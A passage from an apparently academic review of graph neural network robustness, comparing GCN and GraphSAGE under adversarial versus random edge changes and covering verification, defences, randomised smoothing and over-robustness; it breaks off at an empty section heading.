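Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, checked GraphSAGE models exactly. Their program, GNNev, writes each robustness question as a set of equations and inequalities. Each edge that the adversary may change gets a variable that is 1 if it changes and 0 if it doesn't. Other constraints reproduce the model's layers, enforce the budget, and require some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one. A solver then either finds an altered graph that meets all the constraints or proves that none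 exists.

This is equivalent to running the strongest possible attack within the permitted changes directly on GraphSAGE. To save time, GNNev first gives the solver only the last layer, with limits on the values that can enter it. If no harmful solution exists, the node is robust and GNNev stops. Otherwise, it adds the previous layer and runs the solver again.

Liu and colleagues trained three-layer GraphSAGE models that combined neighbours by their mean, sum or maximum. The models that used the mean were usually the most vulnerable. The counts below, inferred from their runtime results, are the numbers of nodes that keep their predicted class no matter which two edges are deleted.

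| Graph | Nodes | Mean | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 1,200 (44%) | 1,943 (72%) | 1,939 (72%) |
| Citeseer | 3,312 | 1,530 (46%) | 2,716 (82%) | 2,545 (77%) |

With max aggregation, the solver ran out of time on 12 nodes on Cora and 101 on Citeseer, so those two counts could be slightly too low. The three models' test accuracies on Cora were close, between 80.4% and 81.4%, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference with mean aggregation.

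A likely reason is that deleting a neighbour gives the remaining ones more weight in a mean. In the five-paper graph, paper 3 is red and has two red neighbours and one blue one. If an adversary deletes its links to both red papers, the blue entry in the neighbours' mean triples from 0.333 to 1. In a sum, the blue entry stays at 1. GCN falls between the two, as its weight on the blue neighbour rises from 0.289 to 0.408 and its weight on paper 3's own features doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. This agrees with the certificates, in which GCN did slightly better than GraphSAGE against deletions.

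Liu and colleagues did not test a GCN, so their results show that the choice of mean, sum or maximum aggregation matters within GraphSAGE but not which of the two architectures is more robust. Their evidence on insertions is also limited. Verification becomes much slower as the number of changeable edges grows, so the node classification tests considered only one randomly selected missing edge per node as a possible insertion, far fewer than a real adversary could choose from. Under that restriction, the mean was clearly less robust only on Amazon, a graph for detecting fraudulent reviewers.

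Sum aggregation may lose its advantage over the mean when an adversary can choose which edges to insert. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Cora, adversarially chosen edge flips did far more damage to a GIN, which uses a sum, than to a GCN. A GIN isn't the same as a GraphSAGE model with a sum, but the result is a reason not to replace GraphSAGE's mean with a sum based on deletion tests alone.

### New nodes and sampled neighbours

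Two distinctive uses of GraphSAGE are classifying new nodes and sampling neighbours. The two main comparisons with GCN don't test the first, because Zhu and colleagues and Ngo and colleagues both had all the nodes in the graph during training. Zhu and colleagues also switched sampling off.

If a node arrives after training, its edges can't have influenced the weights, so changing those edges is evasion. The result above closest to this case is Nettack under evasion, where GraphSAGE did better than GCN on all three citation graphs. The match isn't exact, because those models had already seen the targets' features and original edges during training.

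An adversary could also poison the training graph before the new nodes arrive. Zügner and Günnemann's weight-swap test showed that corrupted weights can make a GCN misclassify nodes whose own edges are intact. These experiments don't show whether GraphSAGE would keep its lead under such poisoning, because its retrained models always classified nodes in the altered graph.

Sampling changes how often an inserted edge matters and how much. Suppose a node has four genuine neighbours and one inserted neighbour, and GraphSAGE samples two of the five. The inserted neighbour appears in 40% of the passes, where it makes up half of the mean. Without sampling, it makes up a fifth of the mean every time. The average influence is the same, but the predictions can differ:

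- If the node changes class once the inserted neighbour makes up 30% of the mean, the full mean gives the right class and a single sampled pass is wrong 40% of the time.
- If 15% is enough, the full mean is always wrong. A single sampled pass is still wrong only 40% of the time, and a majority vote over many passes would usually be right.

Sampling can hurt or help, depending on how close the node is to being misclassified and whether the system repeats the prediction. It would make little difference on Cora with a sample size of ten, because the average node has only about four neighbours. It matters more for well-connected nodes, which are already the hardest to attack. None of the experiments above measures this effect, which would require attacking the same trained GraphSAGE with sampling on and off, with random controls for both.

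## Can defences narrow the gap?

Nearly all the results so far come from models with standard training. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, which change the training, the graph or the way a model combines neighbours. A defence narrows the adversarial-random gap if it prevents more errors under adversarial edge changes than under the same number of random ones. Few papers on defences report both, so much of the evidence covers only adversarial changes.

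### Training on altered graphs

A model can train on altered copies of the graph while keeping the correct labels. If chance picks the alterations, training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{A'\sim\text{random}}\ \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(A',X),y\big)$$

Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst copy within a budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{A'\,:\,\text{at most }\Delta\text{ flips}}\ \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(A',X),y\big)$$

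In adversarial training, an attack algorithm finds a harmful rewired copy of the graph, the model takes a training step on it, and the search starts again with the new weights.

A model can have a low average loss and still do very badly on the worst rewired copies, because those copies are rare. In the earlier worked example, random rewiring of 5% of Cora's edges gave three or more wrong-class neighbours to about two of the 2,485 nodes. At that rate, one of the 248 training nodes gets such a neighbourhood in about one copy out of five. Over 200 training steps, each on a new copy, about 39 of the 49,600 training examples have one, too few to affect the weights much. An adversary, however, can create such a neighbourhood at every target.

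Training with random edge changes often leaves out insertions, although most attacks mainly insert edges. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares random and adversarial training, but both of its edge-based versions only delete edges. On the clean Cora graph, a GCN reached 87.3% accuracy with ordinary training, 87.7% with random deletions and 87.4% with adversarial deletions. Yang and colleagues call random and adversarial training comparable based on clean accuracy, which doesn't measure protection against an attack.

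*Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (2025) also reports accuracies under both kinds of change. An undefended GCN classified 81.5% of Cora's nodes correctly on the clean graph, 69.5% after random changes to 20% of the edges, and 55.3% after Metattack changed 5%. Metattack lowered accuracy by more than twice as much while changing a quarter as many edges. Both losses are unusually large, however. Goel and Kanniainen's GCN lost only 1.9 points when they deleted a quarter of Cora's edges at random, and another GCN, discussed below, kept 76.7% accuracy under Metattack at 5%. The paper's own model, HU-GNN, lost 6.2% of its accuracy on average, compared with 24.3% for the GCN. These averages combine random changes, Metattack and feature noise, so they don't show whether HU-GNN narrowed the gap between random and adversarial rewiring.

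Wang, Liu and Hsieh (2019), in *GraphDefense*, made an early comparison of random and adversarial training. They retrained GCNs in several ways, then attacked groups of 100 nodes by changing 100 edges on Cora or 70 on Citeseer.

| Training | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 40.8% | 74.3% | 39.6% |
| Random edge deletion | 83.4% | 47.4% | 74.1% | 41.0% |
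| Adversarial, whole edges | 83.0% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 40.4% |
| GraphDefense | 84.9% | 69.2% | 74.1% | 62.8% |

Randomly deleting edges during training helped a little on Cora and hardly at all on Citeseer. When the attack changed one edge for a single target, random deletion raised accuracy on Cora from 37.0% to only 37.4%, while adversarial training with whole edges raised it to 55.4%. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that inserted edges do most of the harm, and training with missing edges doesn't prepare a model for them.

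GraphDefense is also a form of adversarial training, but it allows edges to have fractional weights, which gives it a wider range of adversarial examples to train on. A two-layer GCN's training loss depends only on the neighbourhoods of the labelled nodes, so when few nodes are labelled, adversarial training would leave much of the graph untouched. GraphDefense therefore predicts labels for the other nodes first and then trains on those too.

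The result is harder to interpret because the predicted labels come from the clean graph and can include those of the test nodes. The model may partly have memorised its earlier answers instead of learning to handle altered edges. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* raised the same problem for evasion tests in general. Wang and colleagues also report no random control, so the table gives only the adversarial side of the gap.

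GraphDefense also made GraphSAGE more accurate under attack on a Reddit graph with 232,965 nodes. After 300 edge changes aimed at 128 nodes, accuracy was 35.3% with ordinary training and 69.7% with GraphDefense, which lowered accuracy on the clean graph by about 2 points. The GraphSAGE model in this test averaged each node's own features together with its neighbours', so it lacked the separate own-node term that seems to help the usual version.

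### Random edges against poisoning

Random training can work much better when the adversary poisons the training graph. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks* (Ai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a GCN in stages on growing random subsets of the poisoned graph's edges. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights. With four stages, the GCN starts with a quarter of the edges and ends with all of them.

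When Metattack had changed 20% of Cora's edges, this defence raised the GCN's accuracy from 64.2% to 81.1%, close to its 82.5% on the clean graph. Ai and colleagues argue that the attack works best when a model learns from the altered edges and the original features together from the start. Their model has already learned useful representations by the time it trains on the full set of altered edges. This explanation fits the earlier evidence that Metattack lowers accuracy mainly through its effect on the learned weights.

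The protection was weaker on a citation graph with 169,343 nodes. A PR-BCD attack with a 5% budget lowered the accuracy of the GCN trained in stages from 63.8% to 47.6%, and that of an ordinary GCN from 66.9% to 34.6%. Training in stages therefore roughly halved the loss in accuracy, from 32 points to 16.

### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

Another group of defences tries to remove harmful edges before they affect a prediction. GCN-Jaccard does this once, before training. It compares the words in the two papers that an edge joins:

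$$J(u,v)=\frac{\text{number of words in both papers}}{\text{number of words in at least one}}$$

If two papers contain 20 vocabulary words each and share four, they have 36 distinct words between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 4/36, or about 0.11. GCN-Jaccard deletes every edge between papers whose similarity is below a chosen threshold and gives the remaining graph to an ordinary GCN. GNNGuard, a related defence, filters edges inside each layer using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It also smooths the results from layer to layer.

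In the five-paper graph, papers of the same class have a Jaccard similarity of 1 and papers of different classes have 0. After the earlier rewiring, which replaced 1–2 with 1–4, the filter would delete both 1–4 and the genuine edge 3–4. Paper 4 would then be connected only to paper 5, which is also blue, and its margin would rise from 0.061 to 1. But the filter can't restore edge 1–2, which the adversary deleted.

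Ngo and colleagues found GNNGuard the most effective defence on the three homophilous citation graphs. With one flip per target, GNNGuard's average misclassification rate over the three graphs and all seven methods was 5.0% under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning. The table compares the gaps for a plain GCN and GNNGuard, using the most damaging optimised attack in each case. Error rates are percentages and gaps are in points.

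| Graph | Setting | GCN: gap | GNNGuard: L1D-RND | GNNGuard: worst attack | GNNGuard: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | evasion | 18.9 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Cora | poisoning | 18.0 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| Citeseer | evasion | 19.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Citeseer | poisoning | 20.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| PubMed | evasion | 24.9 | 6.5 | 4.3 | −2.3 |
| PubMed | poisoning | 25.9 | 6.5 | 5.6 | −0.9 |

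GNNGuard almost closed the measured gap, and the small differences that remain are within the variation between runs. However, the optimised attacks must have missed more harmful changes on PubMed, where the gaps were negative, because an adversary could always do as much damage as the control by copying its changes. The attacks computed their flips on surrogate models without GNNGuard's filter, and on homophilous graphs such attacks tend to add edges between dissimilar nodes, which the filter removes.

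Averaged over budgets of one to five flips, defences lowered the misclassification rate under Nettack from 49.1% to 32.2% for evasion and from 53.6% to 23.6% for poisoning. The optimised attacks still caused many errors at larger budgets. L1D-RND, which uses no model, was the most damaging method in 19 of the 45 evasion settings with a defence.

### When neighbours are dissimilar

A similarity filter works best when genuine neighbours resemble each other. On Chameleon, the heterophilous graph of Wikipedia pages, GNNGuard pruned every edge, which made it a feature-only classifier. Edge changes could no longer affect its predictions, so its misclassification rate was zero under every attack and the gap was also zero. The test uses only targets that the model classifies correctly at first, so these zeros don't reflect any accuracy lost by removing the edges.

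RUNG, a defence that changes how a GNN combines its neighbours, did better on heterophilous graphs in Ngo and colleagues' tests. When Squirrel was poisoned with one flip per target, RUNG's error rate was 11.3% with L1D-RND and 20.5% with the worst attack. The gap was 9.2 points, compared with 35.6 for the GCN. Under evasion, no method caused errors on more than 3% of its targets.

A similarity filter isn't always harmful on graphs with low homophily. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GJDNet*, compared GCN-Jaccard with a GCN on four homophilous and four heterophilous graphs, under a whole-graph attack with budgets of up to 25%. GCN-Jaccard was more accurate on all eight graphs at every budget. On Cora it always led by less than half a point. On Cornell, which is heterophilous, it led by 9.3 points on the clean graph and by 4.8 at a 25% budget. Much of that benefit was unrelated to the attack,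 and probably arose because many of Cornell's genuine edges lower a GCN's accuracy, so removing edges helps.

A filter can reduce accuracy even on a highly homophilous graph. In Ai and colleagues' test, Metattack changed 20% of the edges. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy was 64.2%, and both filters did better, with 75.2% for GCN-Jaccard and 72.1% for GNNGuard. On PubMed, which is also homophilous, the GCN had 80.1% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for GNNGuard and 70.5% for GCN-Jaccard. The filters compare features, and two papers in the same class may share few words.

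### Attacks designed for the defence

The main criticism of these results is that the adversary usually doesn't take the defence into account. If a defence removes edges between dissimilar nodes, an adversary who knows this can look for harmful edges between similar ones. Testing the defence with edge changes computed on an ordinary GCN only shows whether it stops those particular changes.

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defences and designed attacks for seven of the best known. Their adversary knew the model, its weights, the data and the defence. They also tuned each defence and the GCN to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy.

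The robustness score is the area between a model's accuracy curve and the feature-only line, up to the budget where the two cross. A score of 0 means the model is no better than a feature-only classifier, and a score of 1 would mean perfect accuracy. The table gives the scores for evasion attacks on all the test nodes of Cora-ML.

| Model | Changes designed for the GCN | Changes designed for this model |
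|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GNNGuard | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| GRAND | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.40 | 0.29 |

GNNGuard scored nearly twice as high as an undefended GCN against edge changes designed for the GCN, but lower than the undefended GCN against changes designed for GNNGuard. SVD-GCN, which simplifies the adjacency matrix before using it, lost almost all of its advantage over a feature-only classifier when the attack was tailored to it. Across graphs and settings, tailored attacks lowered the defences' scores by 40% on average, and almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. An initial attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to develop.

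The best results came from GRAND, which trains on copies with randomly removed features, and Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbours with a soft version of the median. A median is much harder to shift than a mean, as the earlier example with one extreme neighbour showed. Both defences kept some advantage over the GCN in some settings, but less than their original papers had reported.

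The tailored attacks also changed different edges. In attacks on single nodes, deletions made up 2.3% of the changes against the GCN and 13.9% against GNNGuard. Deleting genuine edges gets around a similarity filter because the filter cannot restore them.

Mujkanovic and colleagues report no random control, so their scores don't show the gap between adversarial and random rewiring. Their results do help explain how GNNGuard can almost close the gap in one benchmark and do worse than a GCN in another. GNNGuard helps a lot when neither the adversary nor the defender knows the other's method, as Ngo and colleagues assume, but it offers little protection on Cora-ML against an adversary who knows about it.

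### What later work has answered

Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly against some defended models, and these attacks did about as much damage as the surrogate versions. This addresses only part of the criticism, because their benchmark left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence. It therefore doesn't overturn the 2022 results.

Researchers have mostly tested newer defences against standard attacks. Ai and colleagues used Metattack, PR-BCD and a third existing attack, and Cui and colleagues used Nettack and Min-Max. An adversary who planned for Ai and colleagues' staged training might choose different edges. The 2022 study also left out adversarial training, so it doesn't show how well GraphDefense would withstand a tailored attack.

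Similarity rules also have no direct connection to a model's expected error. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by deriving an upper bound on a simplified GNN's test error from the graph, features and labels. The defence estimates how much removing each edge would change a central term in this bound, then deletes the edges with the largest effect.

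The theory doesn't fully justify the deletions. The score ignores whether removing an edge would raise or lower the term, so a very useful edge can score as highly as a harmful one. Jia and colleagues' limit on the error after a deletion is also looser for edges with higher scores. The case for deleting high-scoring edges rests on the observation that existing attacks tend to add them, and an adversary who knew the rule could try to avoid doing so.

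### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the method behind the earlier certificates, classifies a node by majority vote over randomly altered copies of the graph. It guarantees that no attack, including any developed later, can change the prediction if it stays within a certain number of changes. That number is higher when the majority is larger.

Suppose each random copy of the graph omits each edge independently with probability 0.5, and the classifier labels a node red in at least 95% of all possible copies. (A real test runs a sample of copies and lowers the observed share to allow for sampling error.) If an adversary deletes one edge, copies of the attacked graph have the same distribution as the half of the original copies that already lacked that edge. At worst, the 5% of copies in which the node is not red all fall in that half and make up 10% of it, so the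 node is still red in at least 90% of copies of the attacked graph.

Each further deletion can double this share. It is at most 20% after two deletions and 40% after three, so red still wins. After four it could be 80%, so the guarantee covers any three deletions anywhere in the graph. In general, if red has a share $s$ of the votes and each copy omits an edge with probability $p$, the guarantee covers $r$ deletions as long as

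$$\frac{1-s}{p^r}<\frac12$$

Predictions are harder to guarantee against insertions. The same argument applies if the copies add edges at random, with $p$ now the probability of adding each missing edge. But Cora has about 3.66 million missing edges, so even a probability of 0.001 would add about 3,660 edges to each copy, increasing its edge count by 69%. At that probability, the winning class would still need more than 99.95% of the votes to guarantee a prediction against a single insertion.

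Copies that omit edges can also protect against insertions, because they sometimes omit the inserted edge too. If each copy omits 80% of the edges and red has 95% of the votes, red keeps at least 0.95 × 0.8², or 61%, after any two insertions. After three, the guaranteed share is 49%, which is no longer a majority. The drawback is that each copy gives the model only about a fifth of the graph's edges.

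*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) applies a version of smoothing designed for sparse data to a GCN on Cora, with separate limits for edge additions and deletions. Zhu and colleagues' certificates on Cora also cover more deletions than additions, with averages of more than six deletions but less than one addition for both GCN and GraphSAGE. The average Cora node has about four edges, so the deletion guarantee often covers the loss of all of a node's edges.

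Within the guaranteed budget, neither chosen nor random changes can alter the vote, so the adversarial-random gap for a node is zero. Training on randomly altered graphs can help because it may make the model's votes more consistent. In the example with $p=0.5$, raising red's share from 95% to 98% would extend the guarantee from three deletions to four.

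## What does the gap show about reliance on neighbours?

One way to read the adversarial-random gap is as evidence of what a GNN has learned. The argument has four steps:

1. Random edge changes hardly lower the model's accuracy.
2. The same number of chosen changes lowers it a lot.
3. So the model's predictions depend heavily on whether a node's neighbours agree with it.
4. And the model uses each edge without checking whether it is trustworthy.

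The two observations hold up well for a GCN. In *Learning Invariant Representations of Graph Neural Networks via Cluster Generalization*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a GCN on the original Cora graph, then tested it with fixed weights after adding random edges. It classified 76.1% of the test nodes correctly with 50% more edges and 72.4% with 75% more. Kipf and Welling's GCN, trained in the same way, reached 81.5% on the clean graph, so even this many random edges lowered accuracy by only five to nine points. Chosen changes do far more damage, with a loss of 6 to 13 points at a 5% budget. Accuracy collapses at larger budgets, or when an attack makes several flips on one node.

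The two conclusions are harder to defend. Adversarial examples first became known from image classifiers, which use no neighbouring nodes but can still give a different prediction after small, chosen changes to the pixels. A difference between average and worst case is therefore not specific to graphs.

### The best possible classifier also has a gap

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, generated artificial graphs for which they could calculate the best possible prediction. They used a contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), which assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability and draws its features from a normal distribution whose mean depends on its class. The model then joins each pair of nodes with probability $p=0.63\%$ if they share a class and $q=0.15\%$ if they don't. The average node therefore has 3.18 neighbours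 of its own class and 0.74 of the other, similar to Cora.

Someone who knows these probabilities and the classes of the existing nodes can work out which class is more likely for a new node. This is the Bayes classifier, and no classifier with the same information is more accurate on average. For a node with $n_s$ neighbours of its own class and $n_d$ of the other, its calculation is approximately

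$$\log\frac{P(\text{true class})}{P(\text{other class})}\approx(n_s-n_d)\log\frac pq+\text{evidence from the features}$$

Each neighbour shifts the log-odds by $\log(0.63/0.15)\approx1.44$ towards its own class. If the centres of the two classes are one standard deviation apart, the node's features add 0.5 on average in favour of its true class. A node with three neighbours of its own class and one of the other then has log-odds of about 3.4, or odds of 29 to 1 in favour of its true class. Inserting three wrong-class edges lowers the log-odds to about −0.9, which favours the other class by 2.5 to 1.

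At this setting the Bayes classifier correctly classifies 91.7% of new nodes, compared with 68.4% without using the edges. One wrong-class edge changes its prediction for 9.1% of nodes, two edges for 25.7% and three for 46.8%.

Those percentages are enough to estimate its adversarial-random gap. Suppose 1,000 new nodes are classified separately, and 100 extra edges connect them to existing nodes. An adversary can give one edge each to the 91 nodes that need only one, then use eight of the other nine edges on four nodes that need two each, which changes 95 predictions. If the edges are placed at random, about 50 of them lead to the wrong class, and about 9.1% of those reach a node whose prediction one edge can change. Random placement therefore changes about five predictions, so the gap is roughly nine percentage points.

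The Bayes classifier has this gap even though it makes the best possible use of the edges on clean data. It treats every edge as genuine because the process that generated the graph adds no false ones. A gap of a few points in a GCN therefore doesn't show that training went wrong.

### Gap size and reliance

A classifier that uses only node features has no gap, so any gap shows that a model's predictions use the edges. But the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much the predictions rely on them.

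Suppose a model classifies each node only by the majority class of its neighbours, and a node has 50 neighbours, all of its own class. After five wrong-class edges are inserted, 50 of its 55 neighbours still share its class, so the prediction stays the same. The gap at five flips is zero even though the model relies entirely on neighbours.

Suppose another model gives a node's own features a weight of 0.9 and its neighbours' mean a weight of 0.1. A node's own features favour the right class by 0.02, and its one neighbour fully supports that class with a value of 1. The total is $0.018+0.1=0.118$. Two inserted neighbours with values of −1 bring the mean down to −1/3 and the total to −0.015, so the prediction changes. This model relies little on neighbours, but two chosen edges are enough to change its prediction because the node was already close to an error.

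Neither model's formula compares the two nodes that an edge joins before combining their features, so an attack isn't needed to show that the models don't check their edges. The formulas don't determine how much the neighbours' features affect a prediction, because that also depends on the trained weights. Measuring this effect requires changing which nodes are neighbours while keeping everything else the same.

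### Replacing one neighbour

Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, tested GCN and mean-aggregator GraphSAGE this way. They trained each model 30 times on each of three graphs, then changed edges while keeping the weights and node features fixed.

They varied local homophily, the share of a node's neighbours that have its class. They worked with nodes whose local homophily was unusual for the graph. On PubMed and OGB-arXiv, which are homophilous, these were the nodes with less than a quarter of their neighbours in their own class (13.7% and 17.9% of all nodes). The third graph, arxiv-year, has the same citations as OGB-arXiv but labels the papers by year instead of subject, which makes it heterophilous. Its unusual nodes were the 12.9% with at least three quarters of their neighbours in their own class.

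Ness and colleagues selected a growing share of these nodes at random, from none to all in steps of 5%, and built two altered graphs each time:

- In the treated graph, rewiring moved each selected node's local homophily by one neighbour towards the average for the graph. On PubMed and OGB-arXiv the node gained a same-class neighbour in place of a wrong-class one. On arxiv-year it was the reverse.
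- In the control graph, they made the same number of rewirings but left the selected nodes' local homophily as it was.

Every node kept its degree in both graphs, so differences in degree or in the number of changes can't explain the result. The procedure was repeated five times, and the models were scored on the unusual test nodes with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes.

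At every share above zero, both models scored higher on the treated graph than on the control for PubMed and OGB-arXiv, and lower for arxiv-year. A node became easier to classify when one more neighbour had its class and harder when one fewer did. The paper plots these effects but doesn't tabulate their values, so their consistent direction is more certain than their sizes.

The accuracies on the unaltered graphs give a better idea of how much the models rely on neighbours. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model's accuracy was on low-homophily nodes than on the whole test set.

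| Model | PubMed | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| GCN | 36.9 | 52.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 35.9 | 55.5 |

Even the feature-only network did worse on these nodes, probably because papers with unusual neighbours tend to have unusual content too. Aggregation doesn't explain that part of the deficit. The two GNNs lost another 15 or 16 points on PubMed and 25 to 29 on OGB-arXiv. The feature-only network also had the highest macro-F1 of the study's seven models on these nodes, so many of the nodes had features that indicated the right class, but their neighbours outweighed those features.

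GraphSAGE's own-node term made little difference here. But unlike the usual GCN, the one in this study also had a separate path for a node's own features, because both models had five blocks that each added their input back to their output.

The experiment is limited as evidence about the adversarial-random gap. Ness and colleagues chose the nodes at random, so there was no adversary, and on two of the three graphs the treatment helped the nodes. A same-class neighbour usually has more similar features than a wrong-class one, and the models receive only the features, so the experiment can't separate the effect of class from the effect of similarity. Ness and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The experiment still supports the claim that the models rely on neighbours much more directly than an attack does, because the two graphs it compares differ in the very thing the claim is about.

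### Agreement or a familiar pattern?

On a homophilous graph, relying on neighbours means expecting them to agree. On other graphs it can mean the opposite. Suppose there are two classes of equal size, with mean features $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and every node has a share $h$ of its neighbours in its own class. The expected mean over the neighbours is $h\mu_1+(1-h)\mu_2$ for a node of class 1 and $h\mu_2+(1-h)\mu_1$ for one of class 2. The difference is

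$$(2h-1)(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

The factor is 0.6 at $h=0.8$ and −0.6 at $h=0.2$. The classes are equally far apart, so a model trained at $h=0.2$ can do as well as one trained at $h=0.8$ by learning that red nodes have blue neighbours. If homophily then drops to 0.1, the factor becomes −0.8 and the classes are easier to separate.

Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2025) proved in *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?* that, for a fixed classifier on two-class CSBM graphs, more homophily at test time lowers the chance of an error if the graph is homophilous, and less homophily lowers it if the graph is heterophilous. On real data, they found that removing edges between classes helped a fixed GNN on OGB-arXiv, and removing edges within classes helped one on Chameleon, whose homophily was 0.225.

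The Chameleon result seems to conflict with the arxiv-year result, where lower homophily hurt, but the experiments differ. Jiang and colleagues deleted edges, which also changes degrees, and tested on a graph with altered node features. Ness and colleagues kept degrees fixed and looked only at the most homophilous nodes. The proof extends to more than two classes but assumes that a CSBM generated the graph, which needn't be true of real graphs. Low homophily alone apparently isn't enough to predict which change will help. It is safer to say that a GNN relies on whatever relation between a node's class and its neighbours was present in its training data, and on Cora neighbours tend to share a class.

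If so, a trained model should do worse when that relation changes, even if the features of each class stay the same. *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) calls this change a conditional structure shift, meaning that $P(A\mid Y)$, the probability of the edges $A$ given the classes $Y$, differs between the training and test graphs.

Xia and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs with 1,000 nodes in two equal classes. By their description, the training graph had an edge probability of 0.5% between classes and 0.05% within them, and they changed the test graphs in steps to 0.25% between and 0.3% within. Homophily therefore rises from 0.09 to 0.55. (If the paper swapped "between" and "within", it falls from 0.91 to 0.45.) The accuracy of a GCN and three other GNNs fell steadily as the graphs changed. The expected number of edges is about 1,375 at both ends, so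 a change in edge count can hardly explain the drop.

Part of that fall was unavoidable, because at a homophily near 0.5 a neighbour's class gives almost no information about a node's own, and every classifier loses the benefit of the edges. If a GNN were less accurate than a feature-only network, that would show it still relied on a pattern that had disappeared, but the test included no feature-only network.

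Another of their tests used ACM, a dataset with two different sets of links between the same nodes. A GCN trained on one set and tested on the other was 64.7% accurate, and swapping the sets raised this to 80.3%. These figures don't show how much accuracy the GCN lost, because that also depends on its accuracy on the links it was trained on, but they suggest that a shift in one direction can be much harder to handle than the reverse.

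Methods built to transfer a model to a new graph can have the same problem. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) kept the features fixed, added 2% more edges between classes to the new graph and removed more and more edges within classes. Two transfer methods, ASN and UDA-GCN, lost a lot of accuracy, while a method that aggregates neighbours only on the new graph did better.

### When the right answer changes

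All the accuracies so far count a prediction as wrong if it differs from the original label. Gosch and colleagues object that this assumes the label is still correct after the edges change. With enough changes, a node's neighbourhood may look just like that of another class, and a model is then right to change its prediction.

They make the objection precise with a reference classifier, which stands for the correct answer. On CSBM graphs this is the Bayes classifier. Suppose the model and the reference agree about a node on the clean graph:

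- An altered graph is adversarial if the reference keeps its answer and the model changes its prediction.
- An altered graph is an over-robust example if the reference changes its answer and the model keeps its prediction.

Over-robustness is a fault, but it raises a model's score on ordinary robustness tests. A model that gives the same answer however its input changes is perfectly robust in the usual sense, but much of that robustness is over-robustness.

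Common attack budgets are large by this standard. When class centres were one standard deviation apart, adding wrong-class edges to each node, two more than its original number of neighbours, changed the reference answer for 99.4% of nodes. Nettack had a budget of that size when it reduced a GCN's accuracy on its Cora-ML targets to 1%. If Cora-ML behaved like these artificial graphs, most of that loss would be a correct response to a graph that now indicates another class.

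To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many flips a model withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree and average over the nodes. They call this $R(f)$. They then count again, stopping at the point where the reference answer changes, which gives $R(f,g)$. The over-robust share is

$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

For example, if a model keeps its prediction through four edge flips at a node but the reference changes at the fourth, a quarter of the model's measured robustness at that node is over-robustness. The table shows these shares for the same class distance as above, allowing up to as many flips as the target had neighbours. DICE only inserted edges in this test. GR-BCD, the greedy variant of PR-BCD, ran directly on the GCN.

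| Attack | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-class nodes with the most similar features | 25.7% | 26.8% |
| DICE | 23.2% | 24.7% |
| SGA | 7.3% | 22.5% |
| Nettack | 6.0% | 15.7% |
| GR-BCD | 3.9% | not tested |

The share depends mostly on the attack. Gosch and colleagues prove that every inserted wrong-class edge moves the Bayes classifier by the same amount, whatever the new neighbour's features. A GCN's response varies greatly with those features. Its prediction can stay the same after the target gains several wrong-class neighbours with features similar to its own, but change after it gains one or two with more misleading features.

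They found signs of the same insensitivity on Cora-ML. When they joined each target to the most similar nodes of one wrong class, the median node with a single neighbour kept its predicted class through more than ten insertions. This agrees with the earlier attack on Citeseer that picked neighbours with similar hidden representations and did very little damage. So a GCN can be both fragile and too insensitive, and it relies more on its neighbours' features than on their classes.

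A likely reason is that the Bayes classifier uses the known labels of a node's neighbours, while a GCN or GraphSAGE uses labels only in training. Gosch and colleagues added label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges, to the GCN's predictions. The over-robust share under the similar-features attack fell from 25.7% to 19.3%, and clean accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.6%.

Under Nettack and SGA, a larger share of GraphSAGE's measured robustness than of GCN's lay beyond the point where the correct class had changed, so some of GraphSAGE's lead in such tests may not be desirable. But both attacks use a simplified GCN as their surrogate, and the first two rows of the table show that a poorly matched attack inflates the over-robust share. An attack run on GraphSAGE itself might have given a much lower figure.

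### If the labels are fixed

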